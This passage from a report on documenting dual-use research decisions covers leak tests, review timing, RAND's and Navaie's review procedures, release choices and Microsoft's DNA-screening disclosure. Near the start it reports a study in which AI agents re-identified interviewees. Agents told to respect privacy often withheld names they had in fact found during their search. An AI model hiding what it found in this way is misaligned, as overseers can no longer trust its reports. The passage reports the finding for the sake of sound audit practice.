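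By October 2026, Wen and Li had tested 15 configurations of AI models on 822 artificial interviews, which they generated from real people with public web pages so that the correct identities were known (*AgentDoxx*, 2026). The five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Hiding named entities, such as places and organisations, was a weak defence. In a sample of interviews that models had identified before masking, at least one model still succeeded 85.3% of the time afterwards. The rate was far lower for real interviews. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's wider collection and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

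These studies are a good reason to include AI agents in a leak test, but they don't show that agents can reconstruct whatever a team withholds. They concern identifying people, who usually leave many public traces, whereas a withheld tuning method may not exist anywhere outside the team. The more immediate danger is that an agent connects a carefully worded record to a job advertisement that reveals too much.

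Anyone who uses an agent for the test should read its search history as well as its answer, because the answer may leave out what the agent found. When Wen and Li instructed models to respect privacy, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had found it during its search. The team should also run the agent on a system approved for confidential drafts, since sending the draft to an ordinary online service could itself be a leak.

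The team should repeat the test when circumstances change. The ICO recommends a new assessment after new kinds of attack appear or related data is released, and before new recipients gain access. A disclosure record's re-evaluation date is also a good time to repeat the test.

### The test for empty statements

The test for empty statements uses a different reader, who looks for what the draft fails to establish. Auditing has a well-developed model. The PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US public companies, has a standard, *AS 1215*, for the papers that auditors keep to support their conclusions. Under an amended version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work must be able to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions from these papers, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

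For a disclosure record, the reader should be competent in the field and independent of the project, and should answer four questions in writing:

- What did someone decide about each item?
- Who decided it, and when?
- What evidence did they use?
- Which rule or scheme did they apply?

The writer should not help the test reader, for example by answering questions over the phone, because people who read the record later won't be able to ask. The PCAOB has a similar rule for auditors. If they discover a gap after completing their papers, it does not accept an oral explanation alone as proof that they did the work.

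The sentence "After careful consideration, the panel withheld the model because of the risk of misuse" answers only the first question. This version answers all four: "On 3 March 2026 the Hunt Fairness Panel rated the trained model Category B under the Town Hunt Scheme, 2026 version, and withheld it because a volunteer with no programming experience had found a practice prize with it." It also helps to check whether another team could copy the sentence into its own record unchanged. The first version fails this check because it would fit thousands of projects.

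Naming a test does not fully answer the question about evidence. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* recommends that a report specify the claim a test was meant to check and the evidence that the result is valid. It also distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of how well its safeguards hold. The volunteer's success shows that a beginner could use the unprotected model to find a prize, but not whether the organisers' website would have refused to help. If a record mentioned only "a successful test", the reader would have to guess which of these had been tested.

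The record should also include evidence against the decision. The PCAOB requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their final conclusions and to document disagreements. Audit papers are normally private, so they can include far more than a public record can. Hazardous contrary evidence can go in the annex, with a sentence in the public record confirming that it exists and that the panel considered it.

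Correcting an empty statement adds facts, and any of those facts may be a leak. The team should run the leak test on the corrected draft, with a reader who has not seen the earlier one.

### What happens when authors must say something

In 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the wider impact of their work. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, found that a sample of these statements varied in how specific they were and how they dealt with uncertainty. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from the whole conference and concluded that such a requirement needs clear guidance and the right incentives. NeurIPS had by then replaced the statements with a checklist. The statements covered the effects of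 research on society in general, so they offer only indirect evidence about records of dual-use decisions.

Recent evidence from research on AI safety is also thin. In Navaie's ten-paper pilot, only one paper met the marker for transparency, and none cited independent verification. With so few papers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 2% to 40% for transparency and 0% to 28% for independent verification. The four papers that reported worst-case or adversarial results all came from the two subfields where such testing is the subject of the research. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is in progress.

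Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on eight principles of good practice. None received any credit for full reporting, which includes negative results and conflicts of interest, or for keeping a structured account of uncertainties. Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every subfield, but the published averages are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four, so the finding about uncertainty is safer to cite than the one about verification. A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed with 83% of the original scores, which suggests that people can apply the scale consistently. However, the eight papers were hand-picked and may not be representative, and none of this work sampled dual-use research specifically.

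### How three model reports compared with STREAM

The most detailed comparison of this kind is from October 2025, when Reed and colleagues scored the model reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available in spring 2025, so the scores are probably higher than a typical industry report would get.

Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. Only one researcher did the initial scoring for Gemini. The researchers sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. The overall comparison used 23 criteria because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

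Reed and colleagues took the best performance on each criterion from any of the reports and found that developers had at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, including eight they had fully met. No individual test came close to that. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest figure for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

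None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Most notably, none included a sample question, a full account of how testers had brought out the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The last is similar to the evidence question in the test for empty statements. If a developer can't describe a result that would have led to a higher risk rating, readers can't tell how much the test influenced the rating.

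Missing details can change how a result looks. The o3 report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. The models had to choose one correct answer to each question. When the test's designers later used a harder format, in which a model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores might have concluded that the newer model was no better. The designers published their recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have compared its method with it.

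The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models and gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added published human scores and found that Gemini did better than experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. The virology comparison is uneven because the humans took the harder version of the test. Even so, the added scores make the results much easier to interpret.

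Later comparisons are less directly useful. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covered eight developers and newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It noted, for instance, that Anthropic had run its final safety tests on the version it released but had not tested for chemical risks. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no full STREAM comparison of 2026 models. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the independent evaluator METR lists its reports on 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as well as its reviews of developers' risk assessments. Those reports cover what AI agents can do on their own, not how well developers report chemical and biological tests.

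It is also unclear whether reporting is improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index covers far more than safety tests, and the two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added indicators and companies. Still, it shows familiar weaknesses in methods, reproducibility and the involvement of outsiders.

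### Hazard, commercial interest or habit?

Hazard may explain the missing sample questions and some of the missing detail on elicitation. But Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published a redacted question before, and that elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. An outsider can't tell which reason applied if the report doesn't state one.

Other omissions are hard to explain as efforts to withhold hazardous information. The human scores missing from the Gemini report were already public for at least some of the tests, and most statements about what evidence would have changed a conclusion would barely help an attacker. Developers may have found such statements hard to write because they weigh many kinds of evidence together, or they may not have thought to include them.

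Reports on harmless tests offer a useful comparison because concern about misuse can't explain their gaps. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 forum post, describes a table of coding results in the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in which only two of the models' scores were comparable. It also found that Anthropic had switched between averaging 5 and 10 attempts on a science test, and that OpenAI had changed its method on a mathematics test from one model to the next. These inconsistencies could come from habit or from a wish to show each model at its best.

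Incentives probably matter as well. Wan found higher transparency scores among companies that sell mainly to other businesses and among those that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Customers and regulators may have pushed these companies to disclose more, although companies that were already open may also have been more willing to sign. Navaie argues that a laboratory that is alone in adopting strict reporting takes on a burden its competitors avoid, and suggests that conferences require such reporting for acceptance.

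None of these sources measures how much of the missing detail each cause explains. On the available evidence, hazard accounts for a few important omissions, while commercial interest and habit more likely explain many of the rest. A reader who suspects that a team is using hazard as an excuse can check how the team reports its harmless work. If the hunt team also leaves the number of attempts out of its papers on crossword puzzles, the omission from the hunt record probably has little to do with cheats.

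## Reviewing the research and recording the review status

A draft record can pass both tests and still describe a review that came too late to change anything. By the time a team has a manuscript, it has usually trained the model, shown the results to colleagues and perhaps posted the code. A reviewer can ask for cuts to the article but can't undo those earlier steps. Readers therefore need to know when the review took place, who carried it out and what it concluded.

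### Why review at publication comes late

In April 2025, the National Academies brought together 250 people from government, universities, companies and publishing to discuss how to share computational biology responsibly. The proceedings record individual opinions without endorsing them. Several journal editors and researchers at the meeting wanted risk assessment to start well before anyone submits a manuscript. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan called the publication stage "way too late", and Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* described journals as the last step in the process.

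Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that most people who review papers for security don't know what the concerns are, and that authors who dislike one journal's policy can try others until one accepts the work. He had sat on the US advisory board that initially recommended withholding details of two bird flu studies submitted in 2011. The journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health did not follow that advice. After the dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine worrying papers. By the time of the workshop, the committee had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over safety or security. This may be because dangerous manuscripts are rare, because edits were enough, or because a committee finds it hard to refuse finished work.

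Journals have even less control over machine learning. Anthony Gitter told the National Academies workshop that developers can release a model's weights, code and data at any stage, and that some never submit a paper. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said that the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, which post biology and medical papers before peer review, examine submissions more closely as the apparent risk rises, but still need a way to identify what should raise concern. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv warned that removing a paper after it is posted prompts people to ask why, so leaving it up may sometimes be safer.

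The 2022 drug-discovery study by Fabio Urbina and colleagues had almost no early review. Sean Ekins, who ran the company involved, told the National Academies workshop that he had no training in dual-use research and did not assess the benefits and risks. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he said. Reviewers did look at the article, and there were attempts to censor it, but it went online by mistake and was free to read for a month. People who wanted to misuse the technology later contacted Ekins, who refused to help. He said he would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences. Someone reviewing the plan beforehand could have asked whether the conference talk needed a working demonstration.

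Late review can still do some good. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described how Barbara Jasny, then an editor at *Science*, received a paper on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. She had no policy to follow, so she consulted experts, including federal law enforcement, and limited what the journal published. Oye thought this approach was reasonable if the editors and authors are trustworthy. It also depends on which editor handles the paper.

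An early review, like an early risk category, can't take into account results that don't exist yet. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that later developments can make low-risk information high-risk. Other participants worried that computational projects move too fast for procedures designed for laboratories, and that small organisations lack the resources for lengthy reviews. A few short reviews spread over the project would probably suit such work better than one long review at the start or end.

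### RAND's timetable

The framework from Atanda and colleagues spreads its 26 questions over two forms, which the research team completes twice.

| Form | Deadline | Typical time | What the answers can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | With the draft proposal | Under 30 minutes | Whether the project starts, and with what precautions |
| Part II | Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint | About an hour | How the team does most of the work |
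| Parts I and II again | At the end of the project, before quality checks and publication | Less than the first time | What the institution releases, and to whom |

The second deadline depends on the project's length. It is week eight for a 40-week project and week six for a 12-week project. By then the team should have a better idea of which hazards may arise, but still has at least half its work left.

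Part I is short because RAND wants harmless projects to pass quickly, and an initial "no" skips the remaining questions about risk. This shortcut relies on the investigator recognising a hazard. Imperiale said that researchers are optimistic about the value of their work but often unaware of its risks, and he suggested more training. He admitted he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the advisory board. RAND's leaders read the first form as a check. At the end of a project, however, an investigator can tick "no" once on each form, and the leaders sign off if they agree.

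Atanda and colleagues require Part II for all approved projects, but elsewhere they say that the process ends early if the investigator finds no risk. These rules conflict, so an institution that adopts the framework should choose one and state in its records which forms the team completed. The stricter rule adds very little work to a harmless project and gives the team a second chance to notice a risk.

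In the final round, reviewers compare a team's new answers with its old ones to find hazards that nobody expected. RAND expects this round to be quick because teams can copy their earlier answers. But copied answers will match the originals even if the project has changed. A team could avoid this by writing down what it found that the proposal didn't predict before opening the old form.

### Who decides at RAND

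The investigator fills in the forms, and the leaders of RAND's Meselson Center, which created the framework, make the decision. They can pause or stop a project at any stage, even after it has been funded. If a hazard is unusually new, severe or hard to judge, they can call on an independent review entity made up of RAND staff and outside experts. This group may recommend publishing in full, making changes, restricting the audience or, rarely, not doing the research at all. It only advises, and Atanda and colleagues state that "all decisions remain internal to the Center".

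An organisation has good reasons to keep decisions about its research internal. Its leaders know the staff, can act within days, and don't have to send hazardous drafts to people whose computers they can't inspect. They also control the budget, so unlike an outside committee, they can stop the work as well as criticise it.

But the same leaders are responsible for the institution's income and reputation, and both may depend on the publication under review. They decide whether to call the review entity, who to invite and whether to take its advice. If they released the work against the outside experts' advice, the framework wouldn't require them to tell anyone. Outside experts can improve a decision, but they don't make it independent, and a record that mentions "independent review" without explaining this would mislead readers.

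Atanda and colleagues suggest that an institution appoint an official or committee to check that teams submit their forms. They say it may also wish to keep an internal log of projects, decisions and reasons, and should consider publishing overall statistics or case summaries with identifying details removed. If an institution reported that it had assessed 40 projects, consulted its review entity on five and rejected the advice once, readers would learn how often it seeks and rejects advice without learning about any particular project. At an institution with only two projects, however, such statistics would identify the contested one.

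A disclosure record could include one sentence on whether the leaders consulted a review body, what it recommended and whether they followed the recommendation. This rarely reveals anything hazardous, and it lets an institution make the final decision without hiding a disagreement with the review body.

### Navaie's committee

Navaie proposed a more public procedure in July 2026. Under it, a committee meets whenever a team wants to restrict material from a study of AI safety. The committee includes at least the principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the field. If the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company's own safety team can replace the outside expert. The company must still name an external reviewer if the study claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, or if someone will use the study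 to justify deploying a model. For deployment claims, Navaie also requires a formal body that has standing members and keeps minutes, like the boards that review research on human subjects.

The committee completes and signs a template with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk;
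4. which level of the disclosure ladder applies;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want secrecy. The hunt team, for example, could not justify withholding its model by writing only "risk of cheating". It would have to say that someone with no programming skill could use the model to find this year's prize, that many people would probably try, and that removing a few clues from the training data would not stop them.

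The template stays private where it contains hazardous details, but the committee publishes a log entry. Navaie lists the contents as the disclosure level, the re-evaluation date, the categories of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. The list leaves out the date of the decision, without which nobody can tell how old the committee's information was. It also omits the reason, although Navaie's later discussion of the logs includes it. A log entry for the hunt with both additions might read:

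> The trained model was withheld at level L2 (controlled access) on 3 March 2026 because anyone could use it to find a prize. It will be re-evaluated on 1 March 2027. Signed: [THREE NAMES].

Anyone can challenge a restriction through a public corrections channel. The challenger may argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the re-evaluation date has passed. A second committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must be new. If it has three members, at least two must be new, but the third could be the investigator who asked for the restriction. A stricter rule would let the investigator give evidence but not vote.

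RAND requires every biosecurity project to go through an assessment, while Navaie's committee meets only when someone proposes to withhold something. A team that never thinks about misuse and publishes everything would never meet the committee, so the procedure would not have helped a researcher in Ekins's position, who didn't realise there was anything to ask. The committee works best as a second stage, after a short form that every team has to fill in.

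Navaie calls the whole code a well-specified proposal but not yet a validated intervention. The scoring trial on eight papers did not test the committee, the template or the appeals. Nobody yet knows how long such a committee would take to decide, or how often a second committee would overturn its decision.

### Whether to name the reviewers

Navaie wants names because a decision should belong to particular people rather than an anonymous institution. Members whose reputations are at stake have an incentive to think carefully and record their reasons, and anyone challenging the decision knows whom to address. Names also let outsiders check for conflicts of interest, such as an "independent expert" who is the project lead's former student.

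Naming reviewers also exposes them to pressure. Their employer may resent them for delaying a profitable release, and campaigners may pursue them for allowing it. Participants at the National Academies workshop noted that scientists are not rewarded for raising concerns about other people's work, and that the culture can put the careers of people who evaluate dual-use research at risk. A thief could also use a signed log to find out who has seen the withheld material.

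The pressure could push decisions either way. A junior reviewer might approve a senior colleague's work to avoid a quarrel. Another reviewer might vote to withhold everything, since the public would blame a reviewer for a release that led to harm but would hardly notice a useful dataset that was withheld. James Diggans had already seen the most cautious reviewers gain outsized influence even without public signatures.

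For most projects, it seems best to publish the standing members' names, employers and relevant interests, and the overall vote, but not individual votes. The chair can sign for the decision. Withholding individual votes protects a lone dissenter, but readers can still work out how each member voted if the decision was unanimous. If the panel has a specific reason to fear for a member's safety, it can describe that person's expertise and independence in the published record and give the name only to a regulator or another outside body. The record should say that an outside body has the name, because readers otherwise couldn't tell whether it was withheld to protect the reviewer or to hide a friendship with the researchers.

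### What a conference checklist can show

Authors who submit to the machine learning conference NeurIPS fill in a checklist on research ethics and effects on society, among other subjects, answering each question "yes", "no" or "n/a". NeurIPS's *paper information checklist* states that the conference will reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. The organisers can easily enforce this rule, but judging the answers takes a reviewer who understands the risk.

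For the safeguards question in the 2025 version, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. Suitable safeguards include usage rules, restricted access and safety filters. Authors should justify their answer in a sentence or two, even if it is "n/a".

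Under the guidance for that question, "n/a" means the paper poses no such risks, but the general instructions also allow it to mean that the relevant information is not available. A reader who sees only "n/a" can't tell whether the authors judged the work harmless or lacked the information to answer. Authors who withhold a hazardous model entirely might also answer "n/a", because the question concerns release and they released nothing that needed safeguards.

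Each answer shows only which option the authors chose on the form. It doesn't show that anyone else assessed the risk, or that the authors considered misuse before they trained the model. The authors can answer "yes" if the paper describes safeguards, whether or not those safeguards work. A disclosure record can cite the checklist as evidence of what the authors declared, as in this example: "Authors' declaration, May 2026: n/a, because the paper releases no model or data. This was not an independent risk review." The example's last sentence matters most, because without it a reader may assume that the conference checked the answer.

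### What US policy covers

Researchers sometimes rely on official rules instead of doing their own review, so they need to know the limits of those rules. The National Academies proceedings report that Executive Order 14292 rescinded the 2024 US policy on dual-use biological research on 5 May 2025 and called for a 120-day review to replace it. That period ended in early September 2025, and the White House issued the replacement in July 2026. The 2024 policy is therefore no longer a valid basis for a new review, although RAND's framework still quotes its definitions.

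The old rules barely covered work done entirely on computers. According to the National Academies proceedings, US efforts focused mainly on laboratories where people handle biological material. Computational research could in principle fall within the 2024 policy's definition of dual-use research of concern, which mentioned "knowledge" and "information" as well as products. But as Atanda and colleagues summarise the policy, research in either of its two categories also had to involve listed agents or toxins, or a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, together with particular experimental outcomes. A project that only trained a model would rarely have met all of these conditions. For computational work, the policy pointed towards voluntary guidance, and Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University cited this as part of the background to the National Academies workshop.

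Earlier US oversight of laboratory research also had gaps. Atanda and colleagues note that federal review applied only to federally funded research and that few projects went through it because it was slow and opaque. The government's advisory board conceded that the older policies caught only a small fraction of the relevant work.

A team can't assume that its project's status under the 2024 policy carries over to the 2026 policy. For a purely computational biology project, the institution should check the new definitions and record its conclusion, for example, "Not covered by the July 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research; determined by the research office, 14 September 2026." If the institution is unsure, it should record that it has asked the funding agency. A life sciences policy doesn't cover a model that finds flaws in software, however dangerous the model is, so "not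 covered" doesn't mean that the work is safe. A team whose project falls outside the policy still has to arrange its own review.

### Review at each stage of a model's life

Unlike an article, which has one obvious moment of release, a company's model reaches more people in steps. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company also introduced safety cases.

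Staff use of a research model deserves its own review because it widens access even if the model is never released to the public. The model may at first be available only to a few specialists on isolated machines. Once other employees can use it, many more people can give it tasks, perhaps with access to company files and tools. Some of them could misuse it, and safeguards that were adequate for the specialists may not be adequate for the larger group.

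Approval for one stage therefore gives little reason to approve the next. A panel might approve letting the hunt organisers' own volunteers try the trained model because every volunteer has signed a promise not to compete. That promise would offer no protection if the model went on a public website. The record should read "review complete for use by volunteers; not reviewed for public release". It should also show whether the project's own organisation or an outside body did the review, because an internal stage review is different from an outside review of a company's risk report.

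Stage reviews still depend on someone noticing that a model has reached a new stage. Changes within a stage can matter just as much. If the team retrains the model or connects it to a search engine, the audience stays the same but the earlier review no longer describes the system. An institution can list in advance the changes that require a new review.

### A vocabulary for review status

Most institutions could manage with seven statuses. Each applies to a particular item at a particular stage, so one project may have several at once.

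| Status | Meaning | What the writer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | Nobody has assessed the item's risk | Whether a review is planned, and when |
| Not covered | A named body found that a particular rule does not apply | The rule and its version; whether any other review took place |
| Screened | Someone answered a short set of questions and found no need for a full review | Who answered, and who checked the answers |
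| Under review | A named body has started but not decided | The start date, and what stays closed in the meantime |
| Review complete | The body has reached a decision | The outcome, any conditions and any dissent |
| Reopened | An appeal, a new finding or a scheduled date has led to another review | The reason, and whether the old decision still applies |
| Out of date | The item or its use has changed since the review, or the re-evaluation date has passed | What changed, and who will review it |

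"Screened" is separate from "review complete" because half an hour spent on a form gives much weaker evidence than a panel's examination of the results. A review is also complete when the panel refuses a release, so "review complete" doesn't mean "approved". "Out of date" is the status institutions are most likely to avoid, because it is mildly embarrassing. They can set the record to switch to it automatically on the re-evaluation date if the panel hasn't met.

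The single word "reviewed" would fit nearly every row of the table. Suppose the hunt team's record said only "This project was reviewed." The sentence would be true in all of these cases:

- The panel read the article but never saw the trained model.
- The panel examined the model in January, and the team retrained it on 200 more clues in February.
- The only reviewer was the project lead's business partner.
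- The panel advised against publishing the code, and the team published it anyway.

A reader who trusted the word would be wrong about the scope of the review in the first case, its date in the second, the reviewer's independence in the third and the outcome in the fourth. Nothing in the record would give the reader a reason to check.

The recorded scope should include the questions the panel considered as well as the material it saw. At the National Academies workshop, Nick Sofroniew said that EvolutionaryScale had told its outside reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and that they agreed fairly easily. He thought the instruction might explain why they agreed when Diggans's reviewers had not. Agreement among reviewers who were told to focus on immediate risks is not evidence that there are no distant ones. A record could state this limit briefly, as in "The panel considered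 misuse during the 2026 hunt only."

A record that describes a review as independent should also state who chose the reviewers, who paid them, whether they had worked with the team, and whether they could block a release or only advise against it. RAND's outside experts may have no ties to a project but still lack the power to stop it, while the investigator on Navaie's committee has a vote but is not independent. A record can briefly state both the reviewers' ties to the project and their authority, as in "three members, none from the project team; the panel's decision is binding".

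For the hunt's trained model, the full status history might look like this:

> The project was marked **Screened** on 12 January 2026, after the project lead completed the first form and the panel secretary checked it. The screening covered only the proposal, and a full review was needed once the model worked. The status changed to **Under review** on 23 February, and during the Hunt Fairness Panel's review the model stayed with the project lead and the panel. The status became **Review complete** on 3 March, when the panel's three members, none from the project team, made a binding decision to withhold the model. Their review covered the trained model as it stood on 2 March and its possible use in the 2026 hunt. The review was marked **Out of date** on 8 June because the team had retrained the model with new clues. The earlier restriction applies until the panel meets on 22 June.

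The history keeps each old entry, so a reader can see that the full review began before the article appeared and that the March decision concerned an older model. It leaves out how the team retrained the model and whether the new version performs better. The entry for 8 June also keeps the restriction in place until the panel has reviewed the new version. Without that sentence, someone could argue that an out-of-date review no longer restricts anything and release the model before then.

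Gibson, who works for the research data repository Dryad, suggested to the National Academies workshop that researchers register their risk analyses with a funder, institution or preprint server and receive academic credit for them. A dated entry held by someone else would also make reviews harder to backdate. A team that could edit its own log without leaving a trace could respond to a journalist's question in March by adding a screening dated January. The register need not hold the hazardous analysis itself, because the status, date, scope and reviewing body would be enough to show that the review happened when the team said it did.

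## Deciding on release and giving access to withheld material

After finishing its review, a panel must make a release decision for each item. This decision adds to the disclosure tier by specifying when people may see the item, in what form and on what terms. One project can therefore end with a public article, a dataset released later and a trained model that nobody outside the team ever uses.

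### Five choices and what to record for each

| Choice | When it suits an item | What the record must state | What the panel does on the re-evaluation date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | It gives readers no new way to do harm, or the benefits clearly outweigh the risk | Location, version, licence and release date | Looks for signs of misuse and decides about later versions |
| Partial release | Most of the hazard is in parts that readers can do without | What is public, the kind of each omitted part, the reason, and what outsiders cannot check | Asks whether each reason still holds |
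| Delay | Something will soon make release safer | The event the team is waiting for, who is responsible for it, and a latest date | Releases the item, or publishes a new date with an explanation |
| Managed access | Some people have a good use for it, but open release would be hazardous | Who may apply, to whom, the criteria, the time for a reply and how to appeal | Opens the item, or changes the terms |
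| No release | Even vetted users would gain too little to justify the risk | That the item exists, its kind, who decided, and whether the team will keep or destroy it | Reconsiders the decision, unless the item no longer exists |

Full release needs a re-evaluation date because the team will probably produce later versions. If the team has released a hunt model that solves one clue in four, it can't recall the copies, but it can still decide not to publish a successor that solves nine in ten.

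A delay needs both an event and a date, as in "we will release the dataset once the organisers have changed how they write clues, or reconsider by 1 March 2027". The date is needed because the organisers might never make the change, or might make it without telling anyone.

If the panel misses the date, restrictions on hazardous items should stay in force. For a mildly sensitive item, the panel could decide in advance that the item will become public on the date unless the panel votes to renew the restriction and publishes its reason.

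OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, the best-known delayed release in AI, shows why the terms of a delay matter. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of the model and withheld the larger ones, citing the risk of misuse. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the meantime, it shared the model with a few research partners under agreements. OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again after six months, but it had not specified what evidence would lead it to release the rest. Outsiders could see each release but couldn't judge whether the model had passed any test. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and the episode is now useful mainly as an early example of a staged release.

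### How Microsoft disclosed a weakness in DNA screening

A Microsoft project on protein design used several of the five choices in turn. In October 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and the scientist Bruce Wittmann found a weakness in the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous material. According to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, a White House biosecurity official told them at the workshop that they probably didn't want to distribute their paper.

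As is usual in computer security, the researchers kept the flaw quiet until a patch existed. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by Horvitz, describes ten months of confidential work with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Wittmann told Microsoft's research podcast that a first fix took a week or two and that the partners then tested whether it worked for other cases. In about July 2024, they told synthesis companies around the world through the industry's consortium and pointed them to the updated software. A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, followed in December 2024. The final article, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

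Computer security's customs suited this case better than they suit most dual-use research, because a few identifiable companies maintained the software and could update it. But the patches weren't a permanent fix. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told the podcast that the AI tools in the study were already two years old and that he would like someone to repeat the study every six months.

During the confidential period, the partners had to decide whom to tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that they considered anyone with the tools and expertise to replicate the experiment within a few hours already close enough to include. Jacob Beal, whose company makes screening software, said that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This rule limits how many people learn something new, but it tests ability, not trustworthiness. Someone who could repeat an experiment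 in an afternoon may never have thought of doing so, and telling them would then create an attention hazard. A team that uses the rule should also check whether the person has a role in the fix.

The partners then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some urged full transparency so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while some wanted restraint. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author who works for the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), said on the podcast that she had heard some people argue strongly that researchers should never share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic, and others that nobody could build defences without it. Wittmann estimated that the team spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to include and how to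 release it, far longer than it took to fix the software.

*Science* then pushed the team to disclose more. The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz described the same problem on the podcast but did not call the outcome a rejection. He said that the team had explained why it was withholding the more sensitive details, and that the peer reviewers asked for some of them. The team responded by proposing managed access, and Alexanian said that a lot of information missing from the preprint went back into the final article. In this case the journal found that the team had withheld too much for readers to check its work, whereas critics of late review usually worry that journals will let hazards through.

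### Confidential reporting for people without contacts

Horvitz could reach chief executives and White House officials directly. A doctoral student who found a similar weakness might not know whom to call, or might contact one company and assume it would tell the others.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) proposed that developers and outside researchers report worrying AI capabilities in confidence to a central coordinator within the US government. Some reports would be voluntary and others mandatory. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", meaning agencies and companies able to respond, and give them as much time as possible before the information became public.

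Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything, while others might report nothing because they doubted the law would protect them. The proposal is now mostly of historical interest because it built on reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

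The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a narrower arrangement that brings together organisations concerned with DNA screening, has made more progress. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi (2026), in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, report that the consortium has agreed terms for sharing data about weaknesses and is setting up a standing group to coordinate responses. They explain that one weakness often affects several tools, because changes in biological understanding and problems in shared public data affect them all. A finder who tells only one toolmaker may therefore leave the others exposed.

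The record should include a few lines on confidential reporting. The hunt team could write, "Organisers informed 4 March 2026; new clues in use 20 April; article public 1 May." This shows readers how long the organisers had and whether they replaced the clues before publication. If the organisers never replied, the team should note that, so that readers don't assume the problem was fixed just because it was reported.

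### The access scheme run by IBBIS

The Microsoft team still had material it didn't want to publish. To sort it, the team asked what harm someone might do with each item and whether publishing it would change the risk. They compared a would-be attacker who had the item with one who had to assemble the same thing from open tools. Alexanian said this comparison let the team publish more than it otherwise would have.

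They put the remaining material into three tiers: protein sequences that the AI tools had designed, the same sequences with results showing whether the screening software had flagged them, and the code. IBBIS controls access to all three. The application process has four steps:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving an identity, an affiliation and an intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
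3. A successful applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.
4. IBBIS then provides the material. It sends an unsuccessful applicant a list of reasons, and the applicant can reply if any seem wrong.

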